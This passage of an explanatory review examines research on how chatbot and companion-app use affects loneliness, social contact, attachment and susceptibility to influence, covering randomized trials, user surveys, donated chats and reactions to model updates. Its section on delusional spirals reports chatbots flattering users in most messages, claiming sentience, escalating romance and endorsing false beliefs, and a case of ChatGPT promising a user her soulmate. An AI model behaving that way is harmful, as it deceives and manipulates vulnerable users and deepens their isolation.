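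The most persuasive version was neutral and did not tailor its explanations. Adding either warmth or tailoring alone reduced the shift in people's confidence in the experts' evaluation, but a version with both did about as well as the plain one. These differences did not detectably affect decisions. In every group, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the AI. Greetings and emojis from an unfamiliar AI are a poor substitute for a relationship, so we can't infer from these results how persuasive an AI becomes after a month of warmth. The results do show that features meant to make an AI more appealing can fail to make it more convincing, and can even make it less so.

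Kirk and colleagues have collected data that could be used to test the link over time. Every week, their participants also talked with the AI about moral dilemmas, giving part of a £5 bonus to charity, and whether they would continue with the study. The researchers planned to publish these results separately. If the warm versions' lead in donations grew from the first week to the fourth, that would be the first good sign that a warm relationship can add to an AI's influence on behaviour. It would not by itself show that participants had become more susceptible, because they repeated the same charity task every week.

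## Trials that assign people to use AI or give it up

The trials of warmth, flattery and memory mainly compared people who spent similar amounts of time with different versions of an AI. Other researchers have varied the amount of contact by asking some people to talk to an AI every day, or to stop using AI, and comparing them with people who carry on as usual or do something else. The trials below lasted two to four weeks and mostly measured loneliness, time with other people and preferences about whom to confide in.

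Changing the amount of contact with AI changes many things at once. Nadia, for example, might join such a trial and spend ten minutes every evening for four weeks telling a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister. She would hear the chatbot's advice and probably some flattery. She would also spend nearly five hours thinking about the quarrel, and she might otherwise have phoned a friend in some of that time. If her group ends the month lonelier than the comparison group, any of these could be the reason. The trial estimates their combined effect, which is useful to someone deciding whether to use a chatbot but doesn't show which of the chatbot's messages or traits was responsible.

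Let h stand for all the contact with AI that a person had before the trial. Then:

effect of adding use = average of [ Y(h, more use) − Y(h, usual use) ]

effect of removing use = average of [ Y(h, no use) − Y(h, usual use) ]

Many people already use some AI, so these trials measure what happens when they use it more or stop. These effects may differ from the gap between people who use AI and people who never have.

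### A month of ChatGPT for everyone

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one. They also randomly assigned participants to choose their own topics, receive a personal topic each day (such as what they were most grateful for) or receive a non-personal one (such as how historical events shaped modern technology). They measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life.

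Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial can't compare a month of use with a month without it. Loneliness and socialising both fell very slightly over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The first version of the paper reported small differences between the assigned groups. Among people who spent the same time with the chatbot, those who used voice were slightly less lonely than those who typed, and those assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own. But voice also led people to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice compared with 4.4 by text, so five minutes a day was fairly light use of voice but fairly heavy use of text. Matching people on minutes therefore compares different kinds of people and loses the benefit of random assignment. A revised version of the paper reported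 no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

The researchers found a more consistent pattern in how much participants chose to use the chatbot, which ranged from an average of 1 minute a day to almost 28. People who used it more ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and with more problematic use, and they socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. However, the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so confounding could explain the pattern. The earlier scores for dependence and problematic use came from a survey after the first week, so they already included any effect of that week.

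Shi and colleagues later reported another outcome from the same trial. At the start and the end, participants said whether they would prefer to talk to a human or an AI about personal issues. Among people with personal topics, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who chose their own topics, the fall was 5.4% and the rise was 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among people with non-personal topics.

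These results are better evidence of a causal effect than those about heavy users, because the topics were assigned at random. The group with non-personal topics also answered the same questions over the same month, so the season or the survey can't easily explain the difference. Four weeks of daily contact with ChatGPT was apparently not enough to change whom people would confide in. The preference shifted when the conversations were, or could become, personal.

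Shi and colleagues conclude that ordinary AI conversation with "no special emotional design" was enough to produce this shift. That is doubtful because about a third of the participants talked to the expressive voice, which Fang and colleagues had instructed to be more emotionally engaging. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that people may not act on the preferences they state. For example, someone who now says she would tell ChatGPT about a divorce might still call her brother instead.

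### Replika or word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games without AI, such as Wordle. Participants took timestamped screenshots at the start and end of each session. They completed the task on an average of 6.6 days a week, an unusually high rate, and 155 people finished the study.

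The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a scale that covers belonging and satisfaction with one's social life. They also gave similar answers when asked whether the daily task had helped or harmed their relationships. The only detectable difference was that on days 7 and 14, Replika users agreed more strongly that they wanted company, support or someone to talk to, averaging about 1.9 on a 5-point scale compared with 1.5 for the word-game players. On day 21 this difference was no longer significant. It's hard to say whether wanting company more was good or bad for them, because it could lead people to call a friend or could simply be unpleasant.

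Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on differences within the Replika group. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships (a correlation of 0.52), mostly for the better. The researchers suggest that seeing a chatbot as humanlike causes its effects to carry over into human relationships. But in the word-game group, players who attributed something like a mind to the games also reported larger effects on their social lives, with a weaker correlation of 0.33. Word games like Wordle probably have little effect on friendships, so part of the correlation may come from people who give high ratings to everything. Seeing Replika as humanlike also did not predict scores on the social health scale, whose questions about people's social lives don't mention the chatbot.

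### A chatbot compared with another student

Even if using a chatbot does no more harm than playing a word game, spending that time with a person might be better. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (2026), the psychologist Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues tested this with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student texted a chatbot every day, texted a randomly chosen fellow student or wrote a one-sentence journal. 404 Media reports that the researchers told the chatbot to be a "friendly, positive, and supportive AI friend", and that students in both texting groups sent eight to ten messages a day.

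According to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), loneliness fell by around 9% among students who texted another student and by around 2% among those who texted the chatbot, about the same as among those who kept the journal. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the chatbot improved students' mood and expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But students were more likely to show care in return when texting a person. Li suggests that people feel less lonely partly because they can give support as well as receive it.

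The human partners were also starting university, so they could become new friends in a way that a chatbot couldn't. According to UBC News, students paired with another person were the most likely to keep up the routine after the study ended. Some may have felt less lonely because they had found a possible friend, whatever the messages contained, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of having a human write the replies. It does give some idea of what a new student could miss by texting a chatbot instead of a classmate.

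De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) came to a more favourable conclusion in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. According to Knowledge at Wharton, people in their experiments felt significantly less lonely after one 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot, by about as much as after talking to a person. The researchers found a similar benefit when people had such a conversation every day for a week. Both sets of results could be right, because a pleasant conversation may relieve loneliness for an evening, and again the next day, without making someone less lonely over a fortnight as a whole.

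### A month of personal conversations in France

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports the largest trial by far. The trial included 12,365 French adults, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The researchers asked a randomly chosen half to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual, which could include using AI.

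People in the AI group generally found the conversations pleasant. But by the end of the month they were lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the control group, and they reported more depressive feelings. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time in person with friends and family.

The researchers' pre-analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, allowed for effects in either direction. Talking to an AI about personal matters could help people work through their problems or encourage rumination, meaning repeated brooding on a problem without resolving it. It could also make people more willing to engage with friends and family, or it could replace them. The results fit rumination and replacement better, but they don't show that either occurred.

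The paper describes its findings as "consistently adverse", which indicates their direction but not their size. The researchers expected about 8,000 people to finish the trial, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. That is less than a third of what researchers usually call a small effect. A trial this large can detect changes too small for most participants to notice, although small average changes could still matter across a population.

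The effect of being in the AI group also differs from the effect of the conversations themselves. The planned analysis compares everyone whom the researchers asked to talk to an AI with everyone they did not ask, whether or not people complied. This intention-to-treat analysis keeps the two random groups intact, but people who ignored the request dilute the result. Suppose the request led an extra 50% of people to have regular personal conversations and raised average loneliness by 0.05 standard deviations. If it affected loneliness only through those conversations, it would have raised loneliness by about 0.1 standard deviations among the people who had them because of the request. According to the trial registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, participants privately recorded the days they complied, so a real calculation would depend on how accurately they did so.

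The trial can't fully separate the effects of talking to an AI from those of dwelling on personal problems every day. The researchers asked the AI group to discuss their experiences, feelings, goals and concerns, but gave the control group no comparable task. A third group that wrote about the same subjects in a diary would have helped separate the two effects. The journal in Li's trial is only a rough guide, because people who write one sentence a day have little room to dwell on their problems.

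Participants also knew what the researchers had asked them to do. Those who believed that chatbots make users lonely may have noticed their own loneliness more, or rated it higher. The number of dinners eaten alone is probably less open to this bias, because participants count events in the past week instead of judging how they feel. It also has some value as a measure of social ties. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Les malheurs du dîneur solitaire*, analyzed a question about shared meals that was added to a quarterly French survey in June 2025. They found that the number of lunches and dinners people ate with others was strongly correlated with life satisfaction, happiness, depression and loneliness. This correlation doesn't establish that an extra dinner alone makes anyone unhappy.

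### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new conversations, including any held on their phones. The control group gave up AI for a day, rather than not at all, to make the two groups' experience of the study more alike.

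Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. People in the 14-day group also reported more social support and more frequent in-person interactions. There was no significant effect on emotional state, general wellbeing or hours worked.

Most of these people had not been using ChatGPT for company. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. If AI was making them lonelier, it was probably by replacing small exchanges with other people. Some participants described asking family members for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues when they would otherwise have asked an AI. But only 7.7% of the 14-day group's written answers explicitly mentioned turning to people instead. Another 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, and 42.3%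 described little or no change in social interactions.

In daily surveys, the gap between the groups in the number of people they interacted with each day widened by about 0.014 standard deviations a day, or 0.2 over two weeks. This is better evidence of a build-up than the rise in closeness in every group of the five-day memory trial, because here the randomly assigned groups moved apart. The gap may have widened because people need time to get used to asking someone else. Uneven dropout could also have contributed, since 86% of the 14-day group finished the main study compared with 74% of the one-day group. The 14-day group had more reason to finish, because people who complied earned an $80 bonus instead of $5.71.

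People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer showed a larger fall in loneliness, but their usual daily time with AI made no detectable difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years. If so, a person's history with AI would matter more than their current use, as we would expect if influence accumulated. But people were not randomly assigned to join ChatGPT early, so early users may differ from later ones in age, work or social habits, any of which could affect how they respond to two weeks without it.

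Two weeks after the study, the 14-day group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations. Participants were free to use AI again by then, so the benefit seems to have outlasted the break. But the 14-day group also reported using AI less than the one-day group, which may explain part of the lasting effect. The ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference in use, but they came from only 326 people and didn't cover other assistants. The larger estimate at follow-up doesn't show that the benefit grew, because it comes from fewer people (442) and a different statistical model.

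### What withdrawal can reveal

Zhao and colleagues argue that withdrawal trials will become more necessary as AI spreads. A trial that introduces people to AI needs participants who don't already use it, and they are becoming harder to find. Researchers faced the same problem with social media, and several teams have paid people to deactivate Facebook for a while.

But a withdrawal trial misses any effect of past AI use that survives the break, because that history (h in the notation above) is the same for both groups. Suppose a year of conversations has raised Nadia's rating of the driving charge by 20 points, and continued use keeps it there. If 40% of an effect survives a month without contact and the decay is exponential, about 65% survives two weeks. After a 14-day break, 13 of her 20 points would remain, and a comparison with people who kept using AI would show a difference of 7. The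 trial would detect only about a third of the cumulative influence, or none of it if her change of opinion were permanent.

Withdrawal is better suited to measuring effects that depend on current use. If a chatbot makes Nadia lonelier because she asks it questions she used to ask colleagues, this can begin to change the day she loses access. That may be one reason two weeks were enough to affect social contact. AI's influence on opinions may last after people stop using it, so a similar trial that found no change in opinions would be weak evidence that AI had never influenced them.

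Giving up AI can also have effects of its own, because people may make plans to fill the time or talk to friends about the odd study they have joined. These effects come from the break and reveal little about the effects of ordinary use. People who agree to a break also differ from users in general. Zhao and colleagues only accepted users who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many of those most attached to it or most reliant on it at work.

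### Why the results differ

| Trial | People and length | Comparison | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people, 28 days | Different ways of using ChatGPT | No significant effect of assigned conditions in the revised paper |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 people, 21 days | Replika or word games | No significant difference |
| *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* | 296 students, 14 days | Chatbot, another student or a journal | Fell about 2% with the chatbot or journal and 9% with a student |
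| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 people, 28 days | Daily personal AI conversations or life as usual | Higher with the conversations |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 people, 14 days | 14 days or one day without AI | Lower after 14 days without AI |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from sample size. With about 77 people in each group at the end, Guingrich and Graziano could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.45 standard deviations. If Replika had raised loneliness by 0.10, the size of the effect Zhao and colleagues found, their trial would have had about a one in ten chance of detecting it. Their null result makes a large average effect of three weeks with Replika unlikely but is compatible with both trials that found harm.

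The effect a trial measures also depends on what the comparison group does. A chatbot can look harmless compared with a word game or a journal, but disappointing compared with a new classmate. In the French trial, the alternative was whatever people normally did, which for some included dinner with friends and for others an evening of television. If AI makes people lonelier mainly by replacing time with others, its effect should depend on how much company they would otherwise have had, and would probably be smaller for someone who already spends every evening alone.

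The tools and topics differed too. Replika users could talk about anything with an app designed for companionship, while the French participants had to discuss personal matters but could choose their AI. This choice makes the French trial more realistic, because people normally pick a chatbot they like, but it also makes the treatment harder to describe. Some participants may have used a flattering AI and others a blunt one, and the researchers couldn't check because they did not read the conversations.

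The French and American trials support each other, because people became lonelier when researchers added AI and less lonely when researchers took it away. But the French trial added personal conversations, while the American one mostly removed help with practical tasks. The loneliness could have come from brooding in the French trial and from asking colleagues fewer questions in the American one. The results of Shi and colleagues also suggest that these two kinds of use have different effects, because non-personal conversations left people's choice of confidant almost unchanged.

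Giving up AI may not fully reverse the effects of starting to use it. If Nadia contacts a friend less often after she starts using AI, the friend may make other plans, and those plans won't end as soon as she stops.

Another weakness of both trials is that participants knew which group they were in. If people widely expect AI to make its users lonely, that expectation would bias both results in the same direction. The American results are somewhat reassuring, because people who wanted to report that a break had helped them would probably have reported better moods too, and the participants did not.

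### From loneliness to influence

None of these trials tested whether people's opinions moved towards the views expressed by the AI they used. Some of the outcomes still count as influence, because cumulative influence includes changes in habits, such as eating alone more often or asking a chatbot instead of a parent for a recipe. AI use could also affect beliefs indirectly if it leaves people with fewer rival sources of advice, because the effect of each persuasive conversation may then fade more slowly, as in the carry-over model.

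The trials support the first half of this argument. People spent less time with others when the French researchers added AI conversations, and had more social contact when the American researchers removed AI. People who discussed personal topics with ChatGPT came to prefer human confidants less. But nobody recorded what people would have heard in the conversations they missed. Nadia's dinner companions may share her views on the driving charge, or talk only about football. She could also lose a few casual conversations at work but keep the one friend who always argues with her.

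Loneliness is a poorer guide to influence than these changes in contact, because a person can feel lonelier while seeing the same people and getting the same advice. It is also unclear whether lonely people are easier for an AI to persuade. Guingrich and Graziano found that people who were lonelier at the start did not see Replika as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.03), whereas people who wanted company at that moment did (0.40). Lonely people therefore don't necessarily view the chatbot more warmly, and those who do may still not accept its arguments.

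A preference for AI as a confidant is more informative, because it concerns where people would take their problems. But people may choose a chatbot because it is available at 2 a.m. or because they would be embarrassed to tell a friend, even if they don't think its judgement is better. Researchers would have to measure what people believe or do after hearing its advice to find out whether it influences them more.

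A change of opinion could also come first and cause the isolation. The French pre-analysis plan suggests that when people describe a conflict, the AI may side with them and reinforce their grievance. Fréget similarly suggested to Osmonbekov that this could leave someone slightly less inclined to call or have dinner with another person. Nadia might become convinced that her sister was entirely to blame, stop visiting her and eat alone on Sundays. A survey that only counted dinners would not show whether she ate alone because her opinion had changed or because she had spent the evening chatting with the AI.

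## Studies of people who already use companion apps

In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, people used Replika for three weeks. Some users of companion apps have talked to the same character for far longer, perhaps through a divorce or a spell of unemployment. Researchers can't create that kind of history in a paid study, so they study people who already have it. They interview or survey these users, read chats that users donate, or look at what users write online when a company changes the product.

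These studies cover longer relationships but lack random assignment. The users chose the app, decided how much to use it and decided to stay. Most of the researchers also set out to measure closeness, dependence or wellbeing, so their evidence about influence on beliefs and decisions is largely incidental.

### How a bond develops

In an early study, published in 2022, Marita Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 25 Replika users over 12 weeks. The relationships mostly deepened gradually, as social penetration theory predicts, though they varied a lot from person to person. Interviews like these are good for learning how users understand what is happening to them, but they can't show how different the same people would have been without Replika. The app was also much worse at conversation then than it is today.

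*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) began with a survey of 303 US adults who used Replika or Character.AI. The researchers tested a four-step model: how users picture the companion (for example, as something that can plan and remember), whether talking to it feels like being with a friend, how much they engage and disclose, and how attached or dependent they become. They measured each step in several ways, which gave 840 versions of the model. All were statistically significant except those that used one particular measure of disclosure.

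I find this consistency less impressive than it looks. Everyone answered all the questions at once, and a person who is fond of her companion tends to rate it highly on everything, so almost any chain linking the answers will hold. When Hwang and colleagues swapped the two middle links, about half of the chains still held. The survey shows that these feelings go together but gives little evidence of which comes first.

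In their second study, 110 of the surveyed users chatted once a week for four weeks with a plain GPT-4.1 chatbot that could draw on their earlier chats with it. After each chat, they rated the chatbot on the same questions they had answered about their own companion. The table gives two of the results, showing how many points lower the new chatbot scored than the companion on a 7-point scale.

| Shortfall of the new chatbot | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
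|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that people can develop the kind of relationship they have with their own companion in as few as four sessions with a new chatbot. If so, there would be much less reason to study existing users. But scores on the intensity scale, which includes the statement "My AI companion is irreplaceable to me", were still 0.81 points lower for the new chatbot in week four. The researchers count this scale among the measures that converged because the gap had begun to shrink. After a month of weekly chats, the new chatbot apparently made some of the same impressions as people's own companions but didn't feel nearly as special.

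Attachment was also oddly high after one conversation. People who rated their own companion highly tended to rate the new chatbot highly too, perhaps because they brought their expectations with them, or because some people give high ratings in general. If trust transfers in the same way, a bond with one app could make people easier for an unfamiliar AI to persuade. This is a guess, since the study did not include a persuasion attempt.

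### Who is left after a year

Any study of existing users leaves out the people who tried the app and gave up. Suppose 1,000 people install a companion app. After a week, 400 of them like it and rate their trust in it at 8 out of 10, while the other 600 are unimpressed and rate it at 3, for an average of 5. Within a month, 540 of the unimpressed users leave, along with 40 of the others. The remaining 420 stay for a year and never change their ratings, but the average is now about 7.3 because most of the people who gave low ratings have left.

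A survey of one-year users would then reach 420 people, with an average trust of 7.3. Someone comparing it with a survey of new users might conclude that a year with the app raises trust by 2.3 points, even though nobody's trust has changed. The share of satisfied users would appear to rise from 40% to 86%. This effect, called survivor selection, can even hide a decline. If every remaining user had lost a point of trust over the year, the average would be 6.3, still well above the new users' average.

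Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, mentions a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. This may be because students who got no support from it had little reason to still be using it by the time of the survey.

Survivor selection can also make an app look worse than it is. If people install a companion app after a breakup and delete it once they feel better, a survey of current users will include many who are still unhappy and miss those who recovered.

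Hwang and colleagues report that less engaged participants in their four-week study were more likely to withdraw, which may exaggerate attachment in the later weeks. Dropout probably doesn't explain the recovery between weeks two and three. The group shrank only from 95 to 91 people, and four people could not have lowered its average attachment by 0.4 points on a 7-point scale. Other people may have skipped a week and returned, which would complicate this calculation. Selection before the study is a bigger concern. Participants needed chat records from several sessions with their companion, so anyone who had lost interest after the first evening could not join.

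### Surveys joined to donated chats

People don't always describe their own use accurately, and donated chats let researchers check. For *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), a Stanford team surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom also donated chats (Stanford University, 2026). The donated chats contained nearly 465,000 messages, according to ICT&Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026).

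The survey asked people to pick one primary use from a list that included productivity, entertainment and a social or relational use. Someone who mostly plays adventure games with her characters but also tells one of them about her marriage has to choose between the two uses. Her chats can show the second use even if she ticks "entertainment".

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an earlier version of the study, looked at what people used the chatbots for, how heavily they used them and how much they disclosed. People who used them for companionship tended to report lower wellbeing, particularly if they used them heavily, disclosed a lot and had little support from other people. Diyi Yang, who leads the lab, told Stanford University that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI".

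Yang's statement goes further than the data, since people who are already lonely may seek out companions. The result counts against the hopeful idea that people with the fewest friends gain the most from a companion. If they gained a lot, we would expect companionship to go with better wellbeing among them. But the survey covered only current users, so the same pattern could appear if people who recovered had left. The participants who shared chats may also differ from the roughly four in five who shared none, because people probably hesitate most over sharing their most intimate chats.

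### Taking a companion's advice

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on influence than measures of wellbeing do, because its conversations show people asking companions what to do. The researchers read 114 chat histories donated by 110 Replika and Character.AI users who had taken part in the survey by Hwang and colleagues. They left out histories that consisted only of role-played stories, because a declaration of love in a story may belong to a character rather than the user. Three to five people read each history and marked signs of emotional reliance, such as seeking comfort from the AI, and signs of harm linked to the relationship. The researchers kept a label only if most readers agreed on it.

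At least one sign of reliance appeared in 63% of the histories, but that figure includes mild behaviour such as treating the AI as though it had experiences. Two of the 14 signs are more relevant to influence. In 22 histories (19%), the user treated the AI's personal advice as credible. In 13 (11%), the user let it judge emotional matters, such as whether she was overthinking a problem with a partner. Five histories contained about 61% of all the messages that showed signs of reliance.

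The individual cases are more revealing than these counts. One man asked a Character.AI chatbot called Psychologist whether he should still try to spend time with a girl he liked. A woman told her companion, Gackt, that she would hold it responsible if she and her boyfriend broke up. Another woman talked to other people about her problems because her companion had suggested it, and felt that this helped.

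When Gackt kept blaming its user's attachment style for her difficulties, she objected that she was not naive and did not need rescuing. She later confided in it again. A person can evidently be close to a companion, rely on its advice and still argue with it.

Nguyen and colleagues found signs of harm in 12 of the 114 histories, mostly negative emotions and dependency. These often appeared alongside signs of reliance, but part of the overlap comes from the definitions, because "emotional dependence" counts as a reliance behaviour and "dependency" counts as a harm. Dependency was the harm that most often appeared with emotional dependence. The researchers add that reliance need not lead to harm.

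Many of the histories are also short. Only 63 people's records had usable dates, and half of those records covered about two and a half hours or less. The average was 92 days because a few people had very long histories. So we can't tell from this study whether people defer more to a companion after six months than in the first week. A user who trusts a companion's advice on the first evening may have arrived with that trust, as many participants in Talk2AI did.

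### Long conversations that accompanied delusions

The most detailed records of prolonged contact come from people it seems to have hurt. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from chatbots. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, a general assistant, but every participant had expressed friendship or romantic interest towards the chatbot.

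An AI model labelled each message using a list of 28 features, and on a test sample it agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. About 16% of users' messages showed delusional thinking, such as a user's belief that they had discovered faster-than-light travel. The chatbot implied that it was sentient in 21% of its messages.

Because the messages are in order, we can see which kinds of message tend to follow others. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within three messages were 7.4 times their usual level, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times higher. This resembles the mechanism in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, in which a sycophantic chatbot confirms whatever the user has just said. But users' delusional statements became less common right after a romantic message, so romance and delusion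 did not simply escalate together.

After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, or people may grow affectionate in conversations that already absorb them. The most romantic users may also have been the most talkative. Moore and colleagues accept that such topics could be a cause or a result of heavy engagement.

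These patterns cover the next few messages or the rest of one conversation. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but participants averaged about 250 conversations each, so much of any cumulative influence must have carried over between conversations, which this analysis does not track. The case summaries suggest how this might happen. One person asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into new conversations and kept revising it. This in effect gave the chatbot a memory, and the chatbot eventually claimed that the text had helped to create a form of consciousness. Another participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a fictional character.

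News reports describe similar sequences. According to OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026), ChatGPT told a woman that she had known her soulmate in 87 previous lives, then gave her a date and a beach where they would meet. She could check that prediction, but most of the beliefs in the logs, such as the belief that a chatbot is sentient, can't be checked in a similar way.

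The 19 logs can't show how often any of this happens because of how they were selected. Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, some had already appeared in the news, and the researchers excluded logs without evidence of delusions.

Choosing cases by their outcome also makes it hard to identify causes. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, but people who never developed a delusion may have received just as much flattery from the same model. To find out, researchers would need logs from similar people who used it as heavily and stayed well. Even that comparison wouldn't rule out that some of the 19 would have become delusional without a chatbot. I therefore take the logs as good evidence of how a chatbot can take part in a delusion over months, but weak evidence that it was the main cause.

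### When a companion changes overnight

A company that abruptly changes its chatbot can unintentionally create a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that changes people's circumstances much as an experiment would. In February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors, Replika abruptly stopped engaging in erotic role-play, even with adult subscribers in other countries. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder. Because users did not choose the timing, a sudden shift in their mood on the day of the change is unlikely to be a coincidence.

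*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which Julian De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, comparing the 30 days before an update to each app with the 30 days after. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, using terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

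These are shares of posts, and the people posting may have changed. If the Replika forum had 87 neutral or positive posts and 13 negative ones before the update, and the number of negative posts then rose to 53 while the others stayed at 87, the negative share would rise from 13% to 38%. All the extra posts could come from a few very upset users, or from people who had never posted before. De Freitas also warned that Reddit users probably use the app more than most users do, and that the study measured their language, not their clinical condition.

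The reaction was stronger on the Replika forum, which fits the app's focus on intimate relationships. But OpenAI had announced its update in advance and Replika's came without warning, so surprise could explain part of the difference. Some Replika users had also paid for a feature that the update removed, and it's hard to separate their grief from their anger as customers.

Still, the updates offer evidence about attachment that a survey of contented users can't. Both products remained available, and GPT-5 was supposed to be an improvement, so users' distress suggests that they valued more than the service and were attached to a particular manner and a shared past. Their distress is also harder to dismiss than the sadness in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, whose participants knew from the start that their conversations would end after a month.

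We learn much less about influence from how users react to losing a companion. A person can grieve for a companion whose advice she never followed, while someone whose companion persuaded her to stop seeing her sister might accept its replacement without posting about it. To use an update to study influence, researchers would need to know what users believed and whom they consulted before it happened, which forum posts seldom reveal. A before-and-after comparison would also miss any opinion that outlasts the companion, for the same reason that a two-week break from AI can miss it.

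The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* reports that thousands of people rallied under the hashtag #Keep4o, some of them writing petitions, and that OpenAI made GPT-4o available again for a time. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 of their posts and found expressions of grief like those for a dead friend. These people would not have campaigned without their history with GPT-4o, so under a broad definition this is cumulative influence on behaviour. But it doesn't show that GPT-4o persuaded them to campaign, since fans also campaign for cancelled television series.

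Following individuals could fill some of these gaps. A11y Paradise summarises a case study in which the psychologist Anna Hollis corresponded for several months with "Andrea", who had lost her Replika companion of six months to a faulty update. A researcher in regular contact with someone like Andrea can ask which decisions the companion affected and whether she now regrets them. Her answers would still be one person's memories, influenced by the loss.

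### Attachment, addiction or neither

Attachment and addiction are not established facts, despite dramatic cases like these. Dolan describes a late-2026 review, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, that examined 12 studies of social robots and chatbots and concluded that the studies do not demonstrate true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

The conclusion depends on strict definitions. In attachment theory, a person attached to someone wants to stay close, turns to that person for comfort in distress, gains confidence from the bond to explore the world, and suffers when they are apart. Liking a chatbot or using it every day is not enough to count as attachment. Problematic use involves losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm, so relying on a chatbot for reassurance doesn't qualify by itself.

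The case evidence meets parts of these definitions. The posts after the Replika update show distress at separation, and the donated chats show people seeking comfort when upset. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* describes users who could not stop thinking about a chatbot, failed to quit and felt distressed without access to it, which match recognised signs of behavioural addiction. But these signs come from different people in different studies. To demonstrate attachment, researchers would need to find all four features in the same people. Demonstrating addiction would require more than users' own descriptions, ideally including a clinical assessment.

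The review found no proof, but that is only limited evidence that there is nothing to find. It covered work from 2010 to 2025, so it missed the 2026 studies of delusions and donated conversations, and the team did not claim it was exhaustive. Only some of its 12 studies concerned chatbots, which the team assessed separately from robots. The original search records had not survived, so the team had to recheck its sources and rebuild the list. I think the review is right that researchers have not established a new disorder, and the cases are enough to show that some people suffer badly. We can't tell from either how many users are in that position.

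Drawing confidence from a companion is the least studied part of attachment, but it may matter most for influence. Distress at separation and a wish to stay close can keep a person using an app, but a companion's encouragement would change what she does when she isn't using it. She might apply for a job, confront a parent or leave a partner because of it. The woman who opened up to other people at her companion's suggestion is a small example.

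## Long survey panels, usage records and the problem of confounding

Surveys of a companion app's current users miss everyone who stopped using it. A panel can avoid this problem by recruiting people whether or not they use chatbots and continuing to question those who stop. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia through four waves over 12 months, whereas the trials of repeated contact mostly lasted a month or less. But the people in this panel chose how much to use chatbots, which makes cause and effect much harder to separate.

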